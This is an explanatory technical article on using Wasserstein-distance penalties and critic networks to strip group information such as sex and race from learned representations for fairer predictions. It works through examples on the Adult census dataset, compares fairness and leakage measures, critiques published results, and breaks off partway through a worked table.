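# Wasserstein distance as a penalty for removing group information from learned representations

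## Group information in representations and the distance used to measure it

Neural networks turn data about a person into a list of numbers and base their predictions on that list. The list usually reveals the person's sex, race or other group, even if no one intended it to, so the predictions can differ between groups. One remedy is to add a Wasserstein penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty grows with the distance between one group's lists and another's, so training draws the groups' lists closer together.

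The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move mass from one arrangement to another. Researchers were using it to reduce inequality in predictions by 2019, and it is still in use. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, set an adjustable limit on the Wasserstein distance between groups' predictions.

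### Encoder, representation and head

A common test case is Adult, a table of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes. UCI's *Adult* (1996) lists 14 facts about each person, including age, education, occupation and sex. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, trained a typical network for this task. Its encoder passes a person's facts through layers of 512, 256 and 64 units, and the 64 numbers from the last layer are the person's representation. The head, a single linear layer, takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of a high income. The network predicts a high earner if the score is above 0.5.

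The head receives only the representation, so if the representations of men and women had exactly the same distribution, the scores from any head would too. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, see this as the main practical attraction. A trusted party with access to the protected attribute could compute the representations and pass only these to companies, which could then build their own heads without handling the attribute.

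Adult has well-known defects as a benchmark. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. They pointed out that its income threshold of 50,000 dollars was high for 1994, at the 76th percentile of individual income overall and the 89th among women, and found that changing the threshold substantially changed the gaps between groups. Adult is useful for showing how the measures work, but it is a poor guide to how large disparities are elsewhere.

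### What remains after deleting the attribute

Deleting the protected attribute before training can leave much of the disparity between groups in place. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, using logistic regression, a simple linear model, on the Adult dataset. With gender among the inputs, the average predicted probability of a high income was 2.39 times as large for men as for women. Without gender, it was still 1.95 times as large, so about two thirds of the excess over equality remained.

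The table itself shows why, since its "relationship" column contains the values "Husband" and "Wife". *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls such columns redundant encodings, meaning other features from which a model can work out the attribute. Most are less obvious. Cerrato and colleagues give the example of US ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity. A network can also combine many weak clues into a strong one.

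Deleting the group attribute is sometimes enough. Feng and colleagues also predicted loan defaults among about 200,000 users of PPDai, a Chinese lending platform, and their predictions without gender were as even as those from a specially trained representation. Men's and women's data still differed, but the differences had little bearing on default. On Adult, such differences bear heavily on income, and ordinary training still reproduces the disparity. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a network with no fairness term in its loss, and the rates at which it predicted high incomes for men and women differed by 19.4 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the census labels.

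### Measures of unequal treatment

Suppose a network makes the following predictions about 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True high earners | 40 | 20 |
| True high earners predicted high | 32 | 12 |
| Others | 60 | 80 |
| Others predicted high | 6 | 4 |
| All predicted high | 38 | 16 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a high prediction is favourable, the gap is 38% minus 16%, or 22 percentage points.

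The disparate impact ratio divides the smaller of the same two rates by the larger, which gives 16/38, or 0.42. Its usual threshold is 0.8, in line with the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes. The gap and the ratio can rank disparities differently. Rates of 4% and 2% are only two points apart but have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 80% are ten points apart and pass the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.89. Inverting the ratios from Feng and colleagues gives 0.42 before deletion and 0.51 after it, although they compare average scores, not decision rates.

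Neither measure depends on who is actually a high earner. A rule that picked the right 38 men and then 38 women at random would have a parity gap of zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* introduced equalised odds, which compares people with the same true outcome. It requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of real high earners whom the network identifies) and the same false positive rate (the share of everyone else whom it wrongly marks as high earners). In the table, the true positive rates are 80% for men and 60% for women, and the false positive rates are 10% and 5%, so the network misses the two requirements by 20 and 5 percentage points.

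A network can satisfy equalised odds without satisfying demographic parity. If the women's rates rise to the men's 80% and 10%, equalised odds holds exactly, but the network predicts high incomes for 16 + 8 = 24 women and 38 men. This parity gap of 14 points remains because the groups differ in how many people truly earn a high income. A penalty that compares all men with all women therefore aims at demographic parity. In *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019) built a separate variant of their penalty for error rates.

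### Leakage

Unlike these measures, which are based on decisions, leakage measures how well a classifier can recover the group from the representation. Measuring it involves freezing the encoder, computing everyone's representation, training a new classifier to predict the group, and testing it on people who were not in its training data. If the classifier correctly identifies 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, leakage is 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This average of the two groups' rates is called balanced accuracy. Raw accuracy would be misleading on Adult because men make up 67.5% of the table, so a classifier that always predicted "man" would score 67.5% with no information about the group.

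Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why the classifier has to be new. They trained an encoder to judge the sentiment of tweets, using data in which sentiment was unrelated to the author's race, as inferred from dialect and location. A fresh classifier still predicted race from the representations with 64.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They then retrained the encoder against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict race while the encoder learns to prevent it. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance, but a fresh classifier of the same design, on the same data, reached 56.0%.

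Researchers have since found leakage in much larger models. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of about 68% to 95% for predicting sex from the representations of five brain-scan models, none of which was trained to predict sex. For the ordinary Adult network, Shkabrii and colleagues measured 71.7% with a linear classifier and 79.1% with a small neural network.

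A leakage figure gives only a lower bound on the group information in a representation, because a stronger classifier may find more. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) reports an example from medical imaging. After a mathematical procedure was used to erase age from the representations, linear classifiers could no longer tell patients over 60 from younger ones, scoring 0.44 to 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small neural network scored 0.60 to 0.80 on the same representations.

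High leakage does not prove that the decisions depend on the group. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared models trained on skewed data with one trained on balanced data. Leakage was similar in all of them, though the balanced model was substantially more accurate on its worst-served group. On Adult, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, which uses a penalty other than the Wasserstein distance, cut the parity gap from 19.4 points to 1.0. Leakage to a small neural network fell only from 79.1% to 78.5%. Leakage to a linear classifier fell further, from 71.7% to 60.5%, and the model's own head was also linear.

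### The Wasserstein distance

Picture each group's representations as a cloud of points, one for each person. Give each cloud a total mass of 1, in equal shares. A transport plan sets out how much mass to move from each point of group A's cloud to each point of group B's, so that A's cloud ends up exactly where B's is. Every plan has a cost, which depends on how far the mass travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

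$$W_p=\left(\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert z_i^A-z_j^B\rVert^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The vectors z are the representations, and γᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from person i in group A to person j in group B. The masses leaving each person in A must add up to 1 divided by the number of people in A, and the masses arriving at each person in B must add up to 1 divided by the number of people in B. Setting p = 1 gives W1, the minimum average distance travelled, and p = 2 gives W2, the minimum root mean squared distance. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) uses the same matrix of masses to compare two groups' predictions.

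The groups need not be the same size, because a plan can split a person's share. Suppose group A has scores 0.2 and 0.8, with mass 1/2 each, and group B has scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with mass 1/3 each. One sixth of the mass moves from 0.2 to 0.5, another sixth moves from 0.8 to 0.5, and the rest stays where it is, so W1 is 2 × 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.1.

With single numbers such as scores, nobody has to search for the best plan. Sort both groups and match lowest with lowest, and so on up to the highest; paths that cross never save anything. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, writes the general version in terms of quantiles:

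$$W_p=\left(\int_0^1\left|F_A^{-1}(t)-F_B^{-1}(t)\right|^p dt\right)^{1/p}$$

The inverse of F at t = 0.5 is the group's median, and at t = 0.9 it is the group's 90th percentile. The formula averages the differences between the groups across all percentiles.

Take group A with scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and group B with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both have a mean of 0.5. The sorted pairs differ by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so

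- W1 = (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2
- W2 = √((0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3) = √0.06 ≈ 0.245

Matching A's lowest score with B's highest, and A's highest with B's lowest, would raise the average distance to 0.33. The two groups have the same mean, so comparing means does not reveal the difference between them. The demographic parity gap may also be zero, depending on the threshold. If scores above 0.5 earn a favourable decision, one third of each group succeeds. If the threshold is 0.7, one third of group A still succeeds, but nobody in group B does.

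W2 is larger than W1 because squaring gives extra weight to long moves. If every member of B had scored exactly 0.2 more than a counterpart in A, both distances would have been 0.2.

For scores between 0 and 1, W1 also equals the demographic parity gap averaged over all possible thresholds. Shkabrii and colleagues report this average as the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves. It was 0.187 for the ordinary network on the Adult dataset.

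Representations have many dimensions, so sorting no longer works, and comparing one coordinate at a time is not enough. Suppose group A consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and group B of (0, 1) and (1, 0). In each coordinate both groups have one 0 and one 1, so every coordinate comparison gives zero. But each point of A is at distance 1 from each point of B, so W1 is 1. No straight line separates the groups, although checking whether the two coordinates are equal identifies them perfectly. Feng and colleagues considered finding the optimal transport plan intractable in their setting, so they estimated W1 through an equivalent dual form, which uses a trained function called a critic.

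Unlike total variation, a standard measure of how far two distributions fail to overlap, W1 depends on how far apart the scores are. If every score in one group is 0.500 and every score in the other is 0.501, total variation is 1, its maximum, the same as if the scores were 0 and 1. W1 is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second. Risser and colleagues chose a Wasserstein distance partly because small samples from two groups often share no values, and a measure of overlap alone then provides no indication of which way to move during training.

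Because W1 depends on how far apart the groups are, it can be tiny even when a classifier identifies the group without error. If a representation places everyone in one group at 0.500 and everyone in the other at 0.501, W1 is only 0.001 but leakage is 100%. Cerrato and colleagues prove more generally that a network loses no information about the group if every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, however close together those outputs are. The two distributions are identical only when the distance is exactly zero, and a classifier then cannot use the representation to tell the groups apart.

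### The training objective

A network with a Wasserstein penalty minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,W(\mu_A,\mu_B)$$

where the two μ's are the distributions of the groups' representations and W is W1, W2 or the square of W2. The task loss measures prediction errors, and it pushes the encoder to keep whatever helps the head tell high earners from others. Feng and colleagues used a reconstruction loss in its place. They added a decoder that tries to rebuild a person's original facts from the representation, and charged the network for the errors. That pushes the encoder to keep as much as it can about everything, which suits a representation whose later uses nobody knows yet.

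The penalty pushes the encoder to move the two clouds together. Giving everyone the same representation would reduce the distance to zero, but the head could then only give everyone the same score. The combined loss therefore balances the distance against the task loss. If retaining some piece of information, such as marital role, lowers the task loss by 0.02 and raises the distance by 0.1, keeping it reduces the combined loss only when λ is below 0.2. Feng and colleagues could observe this tradeoff because their encoder was a single linear layer with one set of weights per input feature. The more a feature differed between men and women, the closer its weights tended to be to zero.

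Some methods apply the penalty to something other than the representation. Risser and colleagues apply squared W2 to the final scores, where sorting makes it quick to compute. This evens out the scores of one head but does not directly constrain the representation, so a second head trained on the same representation could bring the disparity back.

Papers also express the weight in different forms. Cerrato and colleagues write the general objective as a mixture, with weight 1 − γ on the task and γ on fairness. This is equivalent to λ = γ/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.5 means λ = 1 and a γ of 0.9 means λ = 9. Wang and colleagues set a maximum distance instead of a weight. Even in the same form, values of λ from different papers are not comparable, because the distance is in the units of the representation. Halving every number in every representation halves the distance, and so the penalty for the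 same λ, but leaves leakage unchanged. In one experiment on race, Feng and colleagues set the weight to 1,000.

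## Training an encoder against a critic

The representations change at every training step, so each step requires a new estimate of the distance and a direction in which to move each representation. A second network can supply both. In the first methods of this kind, this network was a classifier that predicted the group. Later researchers replaced it with a Wasserstein critic.

### Adversaries that classify the group

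*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) trains an encoder against an adversary that outputs the probability that a representation comes from one group rather than the other. The adversary's updates lower its log-loss, the standard penalty for wrong or unconfident probabilities, and the encoder's updates raise it. Training alternates between the two networks, by default with one step each. A decoder and a prediction head, trained along with the encoder, keep the encoder from giving everyone the same representation.

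The encoder and adversary are hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey warned that the encoder gets only weak gradients if the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones if the adversary is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, but this helped only sometimes.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, replaced the log-loss with a simpler score. The score is the share of group A that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the same share for group B, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. An adversary that recognises 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women scores 0.4.

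The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no head that uses the representation. For example, if a head predicts a high income for 38% of men and 16% of women, an adversary can guess that everyone with a high prediction is a man and everyone else is a woman. These guesses are right for 38% of men and 84% of women, so the adversary scores 0.38 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.22, which equals the parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least this much. Madras and colleagues prove a similar limit for equalised odds, using an adversary that also receives the true outcome.

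"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" (Madras et al., 2018) reports that its adversary loss gave better accuracy than log-loss on the Adult dataset where the parity gap was small. Results elsewhere were uneven, which the paper attributes to the instability of adversarial training. Madras et al. also trained an encoder on the insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with an adversary that predicted whether a patient was over 70. They then froze the encoder and trained new heads to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Their method came closest of the five tested to equalised odds on seven of the ten tasks. A network with a fairness penalty only on its outputs was, on average, about as unequal on the new tasks as a network with no penalty. This favours penalising the representation when other people will train their own heads on it.

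But the upper limit holds for the best possible adversary, and training may produce a much weaker one. In 2019 Feng and colleagues tried both methods on the Adult dataset with three-layer networks. The trained adversary could not predict gender, but a new classifier of the same architecture, trained afterward, usually separated men from women well. They gave no figures because the results were unstable. Elazar and Goldberg had measured the same failure on tweets a year earlier. During training, the encoder only has to make the adversary fail with its current parameters, whereas a new classifier can train for as long as it needs on fixed representations.

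*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) introduced a more stable way to train an encoder against an adversary and reported better removal of group information. It still warned that a strong classifier may recover what a weak adversary missed.

### The dual form of W1

Feng and colleagues proposed reducing the distance between the groups directly. Their dual form of W1 comes from a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which replaces the search over transport plans with a search over functions:

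$$W_1(\mu_A,\mu_B)=\max_{\lVert f\rVert_L\le 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu_A}[f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu_B}[f(z)]\right)$$

The critic f assigns a number to each representation z. The condition under the "max" limits its Lipschitz constant to at most 1, so its values at two points can differ by no more than the distance between them. W1 is the largest possible difference between such a critic's average value on group A and its average value on group B.

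Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Any transport plan γ uses each group's mass exactly once, so

$$\mathbb{E}_A[f]-\mathbb{E}_B[f]=\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\left(f(z_i^A)-f(z_j^B)\right)\le\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\lVert z_i^A-z_j^B\rVert$$

Therefore, no critic within the slope limit can produce a gap larger than the cost of any transport plan. It is harder to prove that the best such critic's gap equals the cost of the lowest-cost plan.

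In the earlier example, group A has scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and group B has scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Let the critic be f(z) = |z − 0.5|, the distance from the middle.

- Group A's average is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.267.
- Group B's average is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.067.

The gap is 0.2, the same as the W1 found by sorting the scores. No critic can produce a larger gap, because there is a transport plan that moves the scores an average distance of 0.2.

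The critic also shows how to bring the groups together. Its values rise with distance from 0.5, so closing the gap means moving A's outer scores towards 0.5 and B's outer scores away from it. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) proved in *Wasserstein GAN* that this direction is correct in general, because under mild conditions the gradient of W1 is the gradient of the gap with the best critic held fixed. They worked on image generation, where the two distributions are real images and a network's imitations. Feng and colleagues replaced these with two groups of people.

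### Where a classifier's loss is flat

Suppose everyone in group A has the representation 0 and everyone in group B has the representation θ. All the mass must move a distance of |θ|, so W1 = |θ|. If θ is positive, the best critic is f(z) = −z, and the gap between its mean outputs for the two groups shrinks steadily as θ approaches 0.

An adversary trained with log-loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which is the average of the two groups' Kullback–Leibler divergences from an equal mixture of both. When the groups are the same size, the lowest log-loss any classifier can reach is log 2 minus this divergence. In the example, the mixture has half its mass at each point, so each group's divergence from it is log(1 ÷ ½) = log 2, or about 0.693, for every θ except 0, where it is zero.

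| θ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

If the encoder moves group B nine tenths of the way towards group A, a perfect classifier still separates the groups perfectly, so the penalty doesn't change and the encoder gets no gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with two parallel lines. Real classifiers are imperfect and give some gradient, but it fades as they improve, which is the difficulty Edwards and Storkey described. A critic's gradient becomes more reliable with training, so Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic as close to its optimum as possible before each update to the other network.

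### The training loop

With a critic, the whole problem becomes

$$\min_{\text{encoder, head}}\;\max_{f}\;\; L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_A[f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_B[f(z)]\right)$$

where f must respect the slope limit. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Draw a batch of people from each group, equal in size, and compute their representations with the current encoder.
2. Subtract the critic's average for group B from its average for group A, and adjust the critic to widen this gap.
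3. Enforce the slope limit.
4. Repeat until the critic is close to its best. Arjovsky and colleagues made five critic updates for each update of the other network, with new batches each time. Feng and colleagues continued until the gap changed by less than 0.001.
5. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the encoder, together with its head or decoder, to lower the task loss plus λ times the gap.
6. Start again with new batches.

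Suppose each representation is a single number, and a batch contains 2 and 4 from group A and 1 and 1 from group B. The critic f(z) = z gives a gap of 3 − 1 = 2 between the group averages, which equals W1. Each number has a weight of 1/2 in its group's average. If a gradient step on the penalty could change the numbers directly, a step of size 0.1 with λ = 1 would lower both of A's numbers by 0.05 and raise both of B's by 0.05, reducing the gap to 1.9. With λ = 10, each number would move ten times as far.

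### Limiting the critic's slope

Without a slope limit, the gap has no maximum, because doubling the critic's outputs doubles the gap. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by weight clipping. After each update, they reset any critic weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any below −0.01 to −0.01.

Clipping keeps the critic's Lipschitz constant at or below some number K, which depends on the clipping range and the critic's architecture. The resulting gap is at most K times W1, so clipping rescales the penalty. For example, a linear critic with 12 weights, each clipped to [−0.01, 0.01], has a slope of at most 0.01 × √12 ≈ 0.035. With that critic, the penalty at λ = 10 is no larger than the penalty at λ = 0.35 with W1 itself.

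Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the limit. A wide clipping range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained clipped critics to their optimum on simple artificial data. The critics learned very simple functions and missed finer features of the distributions' shapes, and their weights piled up at the two ends of the permitted range.

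Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's own loss:

$$10\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\left[\left(\lVert\nabla f(\hat z)\rVert-1\right)^2\right],\qquad \hat z=\epsilon z^A+(1-\epsilon)z^B$$

Each ẑ lies on the line segment between a random member of one group and a random member of the other, at a position set by ε, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero when the critic's slope at these points is 1. The target is 1 because the best critic has that slope along the lines joining points matched by the optimal transport plan. The pairs used here are random instead of matched by that plan, so the penalty enforces the limit on the critic's slope only approximately, and mainly between the groups.

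A critic with a gradient penalty was much more reliable than a classifier adversary for generating images. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 random architectures both ways. At a moderate threshold of image quality, 147 succeeded only with the gradient penalty, 42 succeeded with either method, and none succeeded only with the classifier.

That advantage has not carried over to every fairness problem. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) tried the gradient penalty and another newer technique, and both did worse than clipping at 0.01. Their method uses two networks, one for the task and one that predicts the group. The critic compares pairs of internal vectors that the two networks compute from the same text with pairs that come from different texts. If the critic cannot give the two sets of pairs different average scores, the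 task network's vectors are unrelated to the group network's.

The method was tested on classifying the sentiment of tweets written in two dialects of American English. The root-mean-square gap between the dialect groups' true positive rates across the two sentiments fell from 38.8 to 8.6 percentage points, and balanced accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.2%. Although the decisions became much more even, the representation still revealed the author's group, with leakage falling only from 87.9% to 86.9%.

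### Four datasets and a linear critic

Feng and colleagues used clipping with a critic that computes a single weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. They tested it with gender as the protected attribute on four datasets: Adult; Statlog, a set of German credit records; Fraud, the PPDai loan data; and Investor, where the task is to identify PPDai users who invest more than $73,000.

Their encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, and they measured the mean squared error of its reconstructions. For comparison, they trained plain autoencoders with and without the gender column, and LFR, a 2013 method that represents each person by how closely they match a set of prototypes.

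| | Adult | Statlog | Fraud | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 1,000 | 205,835 | 9,827 |
| Numbers per representation | 12 | 23 | 30 | 5 |
| Weight λ | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Error, plain autoencoder | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Error, gender deleted | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Error, with critic | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Error, LFR | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

The critic raised the error by a factor of between 1.5 and about 10, but LFR's error was far higher. Feng and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so guessing the average for one of them would give an error of 1. LFR therefore kept little of the original detail.

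Logistic regressions trained on the encoder's representations gave men and women the closest average scores of any method tested, except on Fraud, where deleting gender did equally well. They predicted the labels better than regressions trained on LFR's representations, but worse than methods with no fairness term. The encoder was trained on the entire dataset, including the people later used to test the regressions, so these results do not show how well the method works for new people.

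Feng and colleagues also added discrimination to the data to test whether the method would undo it. They matched each man with the most similar woman, kept the pairs in which both had favourable labels, and changed the woman's label to unfavourable. On Adult, this altered 1,399 labels. A linear classifier trained on the altered data gave 84.4% of these women a favourable prediction when it used the learned representation, compared with 40.6% when it used the original features. On Statlog, with 93 altered labels, the figures were 46.2% and 8.6%. However, they tuned each classifier to restore as many labels as possible, which requires knowing which labels are wrong.

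### More than two groups

The Adult dataset records five categories of race. Feng and colleagues compared each group with everyone else, which gave them five distances to reduce rather than the ten they would get from comparing every pair. If all five are zero, every group has the same distribution as the whole population, and therefore as every other group. They trained on each group for 10 iterations before moving to the next, and found that one shared linear critic worked about as well as five separate ones.

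The encoder in this experiment had three layers and 10 outputs, and λ was 1,000. The table gives each group's average predicted probability of a high income and its reported distance from everyone else.

| | American Indian or Eskimo | Asian or Pacific Islander | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, original features | 0.185 | 0.261 | 0.153 | 0.160 | 0.255 |
| Score, learned representation | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
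| Distance, original features | 0.468 | 0.430 | 0.281 | 0.418 | 0.274 |
| Distance, learned representation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0017 |

The parity ratio, the highest group average divided by the lowest, fell from 1.70 to 1.01. The F1 score, which combines the share of high earners found with the share of high predictions that are correct, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. About half of the fall in F1 came from the autoencoder itself, since a plain autoencoder with the same layers and no critic reached only 0.53. Because the choice of encoder affects the score, and the gender experiments used a different encoder, the results do not establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that hiding race reduces predictive performance more than hiding gender.

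They also suggested that the equal scores, all near 0.24, might indicate how each group would have fared without discrimination. A simpler explanation is that 24% of people in Adult are high earners, and a logistic regression's average score normally matches that share. Once the groups' averages are equal, each has to be about 0.24, whatever caused the original differences.

### What a linear critic misses

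A linear critic has the form f(z) = w·z, where w is a list of weights. Its gap depends only on the groups' mean representations, m_A and m_B:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[w\cdot z]-\mathbb{E}_B[w\cdot z]=w\cdot(m_A-m_B)$$

For a linear critic with a slope limit of 1, the largest possible gap between the groups' average outputs is the distance between their means. In the three-score example both means are 0.5, so every linear critic gives a gap of zero, although W1 is 0.2. The same happens when each group occupies a different pair of opposite corners of a unit square, where both means are (0.5, 0.5) and W1 is 1. In both cases the penalty is already zero, so it doesn't push the encoder to remove the remaining difference between the groups.

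The distance between means is never more than W1 and can be far less. Feng and colleagues prove that a small W1 limits the difference in average scores for any head with a limited slope. However, their critic gives only a lower bound on W1, so a small estimate from the critic does not guarantee that this difference is small.

Feng and colleagues' tests could not easily have exposed the problem. Logistic regression also starts with a weighted sum of the representation, so when the group means are equal, the average sums are equal and the average scores are usually similar. Matching the means alone could therefore produce the parity ratio of 1.01. Training a new nonlinear classifier to predict the group would have been a harder test. Feng and colleagues applied this test to the earlier adversaries but report no such result for their own representations.

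The tiny distances in the race table do not settle the matter, because the paper does not state how they were calculated. One row is also suspect, because its distances for a linear autoencoder are identical to the average scores for a multilayer one. A copy of the code for the experiments of Feng and colleagues has a setting for the number of "bins" used in calculating the distance. This suggests that the distance was calculated from a histogram, which counts the people in each interval, rather than with the critic. The default is two bins, but it is for a dataset that is not in the paper.

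A coarse histogram can miss the same differences that a linear critic misses. If the three-score example is split into two bins at 0.5, with 0.5 counted in the upper bin, each group has one score in the lower bin and two in the upper. The histograms then match, and the estimated distance is zero. If the published distances came from bins this wide, the groups could still differ greatly.

The penalty also depends on scale. An autoencoder can lower it by shrinking every number in the representation, and its decoder can scale them up again with no increase in reconstruction error. The objective of Feng and colleagues doesn't prevent this, and a weight of 1,000 favors it. Part of the drop from 0.468 to 0.001 could therefore come from shrinkage, which removes no information about race.

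### Reweighting people with a critic

A critic can also be used to set each person's weight in training. Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation*, trained a multilayer critic with a gradient penalty to give the majority group higher values than the minority. They then reduced the majority's total weight to match the minority's, giving more of it to the majority members with the lowest critic values, who most resembled the minority. They limited how uneven the weights could be so that the method didn't rely on a handful of people. They trained the encoder and head on the weighted data, alternating these updates with updates to the critic and weights.

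The method reduced the demographic parity gap with little change in accuracy. The image task was to detect whether a person in a photograph was wearing a hat, and 70% of the people in the data were men.

| | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6.0 points | 0.8 points | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Adult | 17.8 points | 1.3 points | 83.1% | 83.0% |
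| German credit | 15.4 points | 1.1 points | 70.1% | 70.0% |

Differences in error rates between groups did not improve as consistently. On Adult, the difference in false negative rates grew from 6.1 to 7.2 points, and the difference in false positive rates shrank from 17.0 to 10.5 points but reversed direction.

On the photographs, the distance between men and women fell from 15.87 to 0.23. Zhao and colleagues caution that this kind of critic may not approximate the Wasserstein distance correctly. The 0.23 is also the distance after the men were reweighted. Every man counts equally when the encoder processes new photographs, so anyone who trains a new head on its representations without the weights would face the larger difference again.

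## Computing the penalty without a critic

A critic needs several updates for every update of the encoder, and its gap may still be well below W1. Researchers can avoid the second network by computing the penalty directly from the data. They can sort single scores, and for whole representations they can use random projections, Sinkhorn iterations or a formula for Gaussian distributions. The estimates of computation below assume batches of 500 people per group and representations of 64 numbers.

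### Sorting scores

For single scores, sorting gives the exact distance even when the groups differ in size. Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes (2025), in *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients*, write the squared distance as

$$W_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_{ij}\,(u_i-v_j)^2$$

The u's are group A's n scores and the v's are group B's m scores, both in ascending order. To find the masses R, we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal parts for group A and m equal parts for group B. Rᵢⱼ is the length of the overlap between A's part i and B's part j.

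Suppose group A has scores 0.3 and 0.9, and group B has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The masses are

| | B: 0.2 | B: 0.4 | B: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A: 0.9 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

- W2² = 1/3 × 0.1² + 1/6 × 0.1² + 1/6 × 0.5² + 1/3 × 0.3² ≈ 0.077
- W1 = 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.233

A small change in a score leaves the order, and therefore R, as it was. The derivative is then simple:

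$$\frac{\partial W_2^2}{\partial u_i}=2\sum_j R_{ij}\,(u_i-v_j)$$

The derivative of W2² is 0.367 with respect to the score of 0.9 and 0.033 with respect to the score of 0.3. For B's three scores, the derivatives are −0.067, −0.133 and −0.2. With λ = 1, a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers 0.9 to 0.863, raises 0.6 to 0.62, and reduces W2² from 0.077 to 0.058. In training, the software passes these derivatives back through the head to the encoder.

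The derivative of W1 with respect to a score depends only on whether its matched scores in the other group are higher or lower, not on how far apart they are. For the score of 0.9 the derivative is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the score were 0.7. The derivative of squared W2 is larger for scores that are farther from their matches.

Sorting is very cheap. A group of 500 scores takes about 4,500 comparisons.

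### The parity gap at every threshold

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, prove that W1 between two groups' scores is the average parity gap over all thresholds τ:

$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|P(s_A>\tau)-P(s_B>\tau)\right|d\tau$$

Plotting each group's cumulative distribution, the share of its scores at or below each value, shows why. W1 is the area between the two curves, because it adds up the horizontal gaps between scores at the same percentile. Adding up the vertical gaps gives the same area. The vertical gap at a threshold τ is the difference between the two groups' shares of scores at or below τ. The shares above τ differ by the same amount, which is the parity gap at τ.

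The five scores above confirm the result.

| Threshold | Share of A above | Share of B above | Gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.033 |
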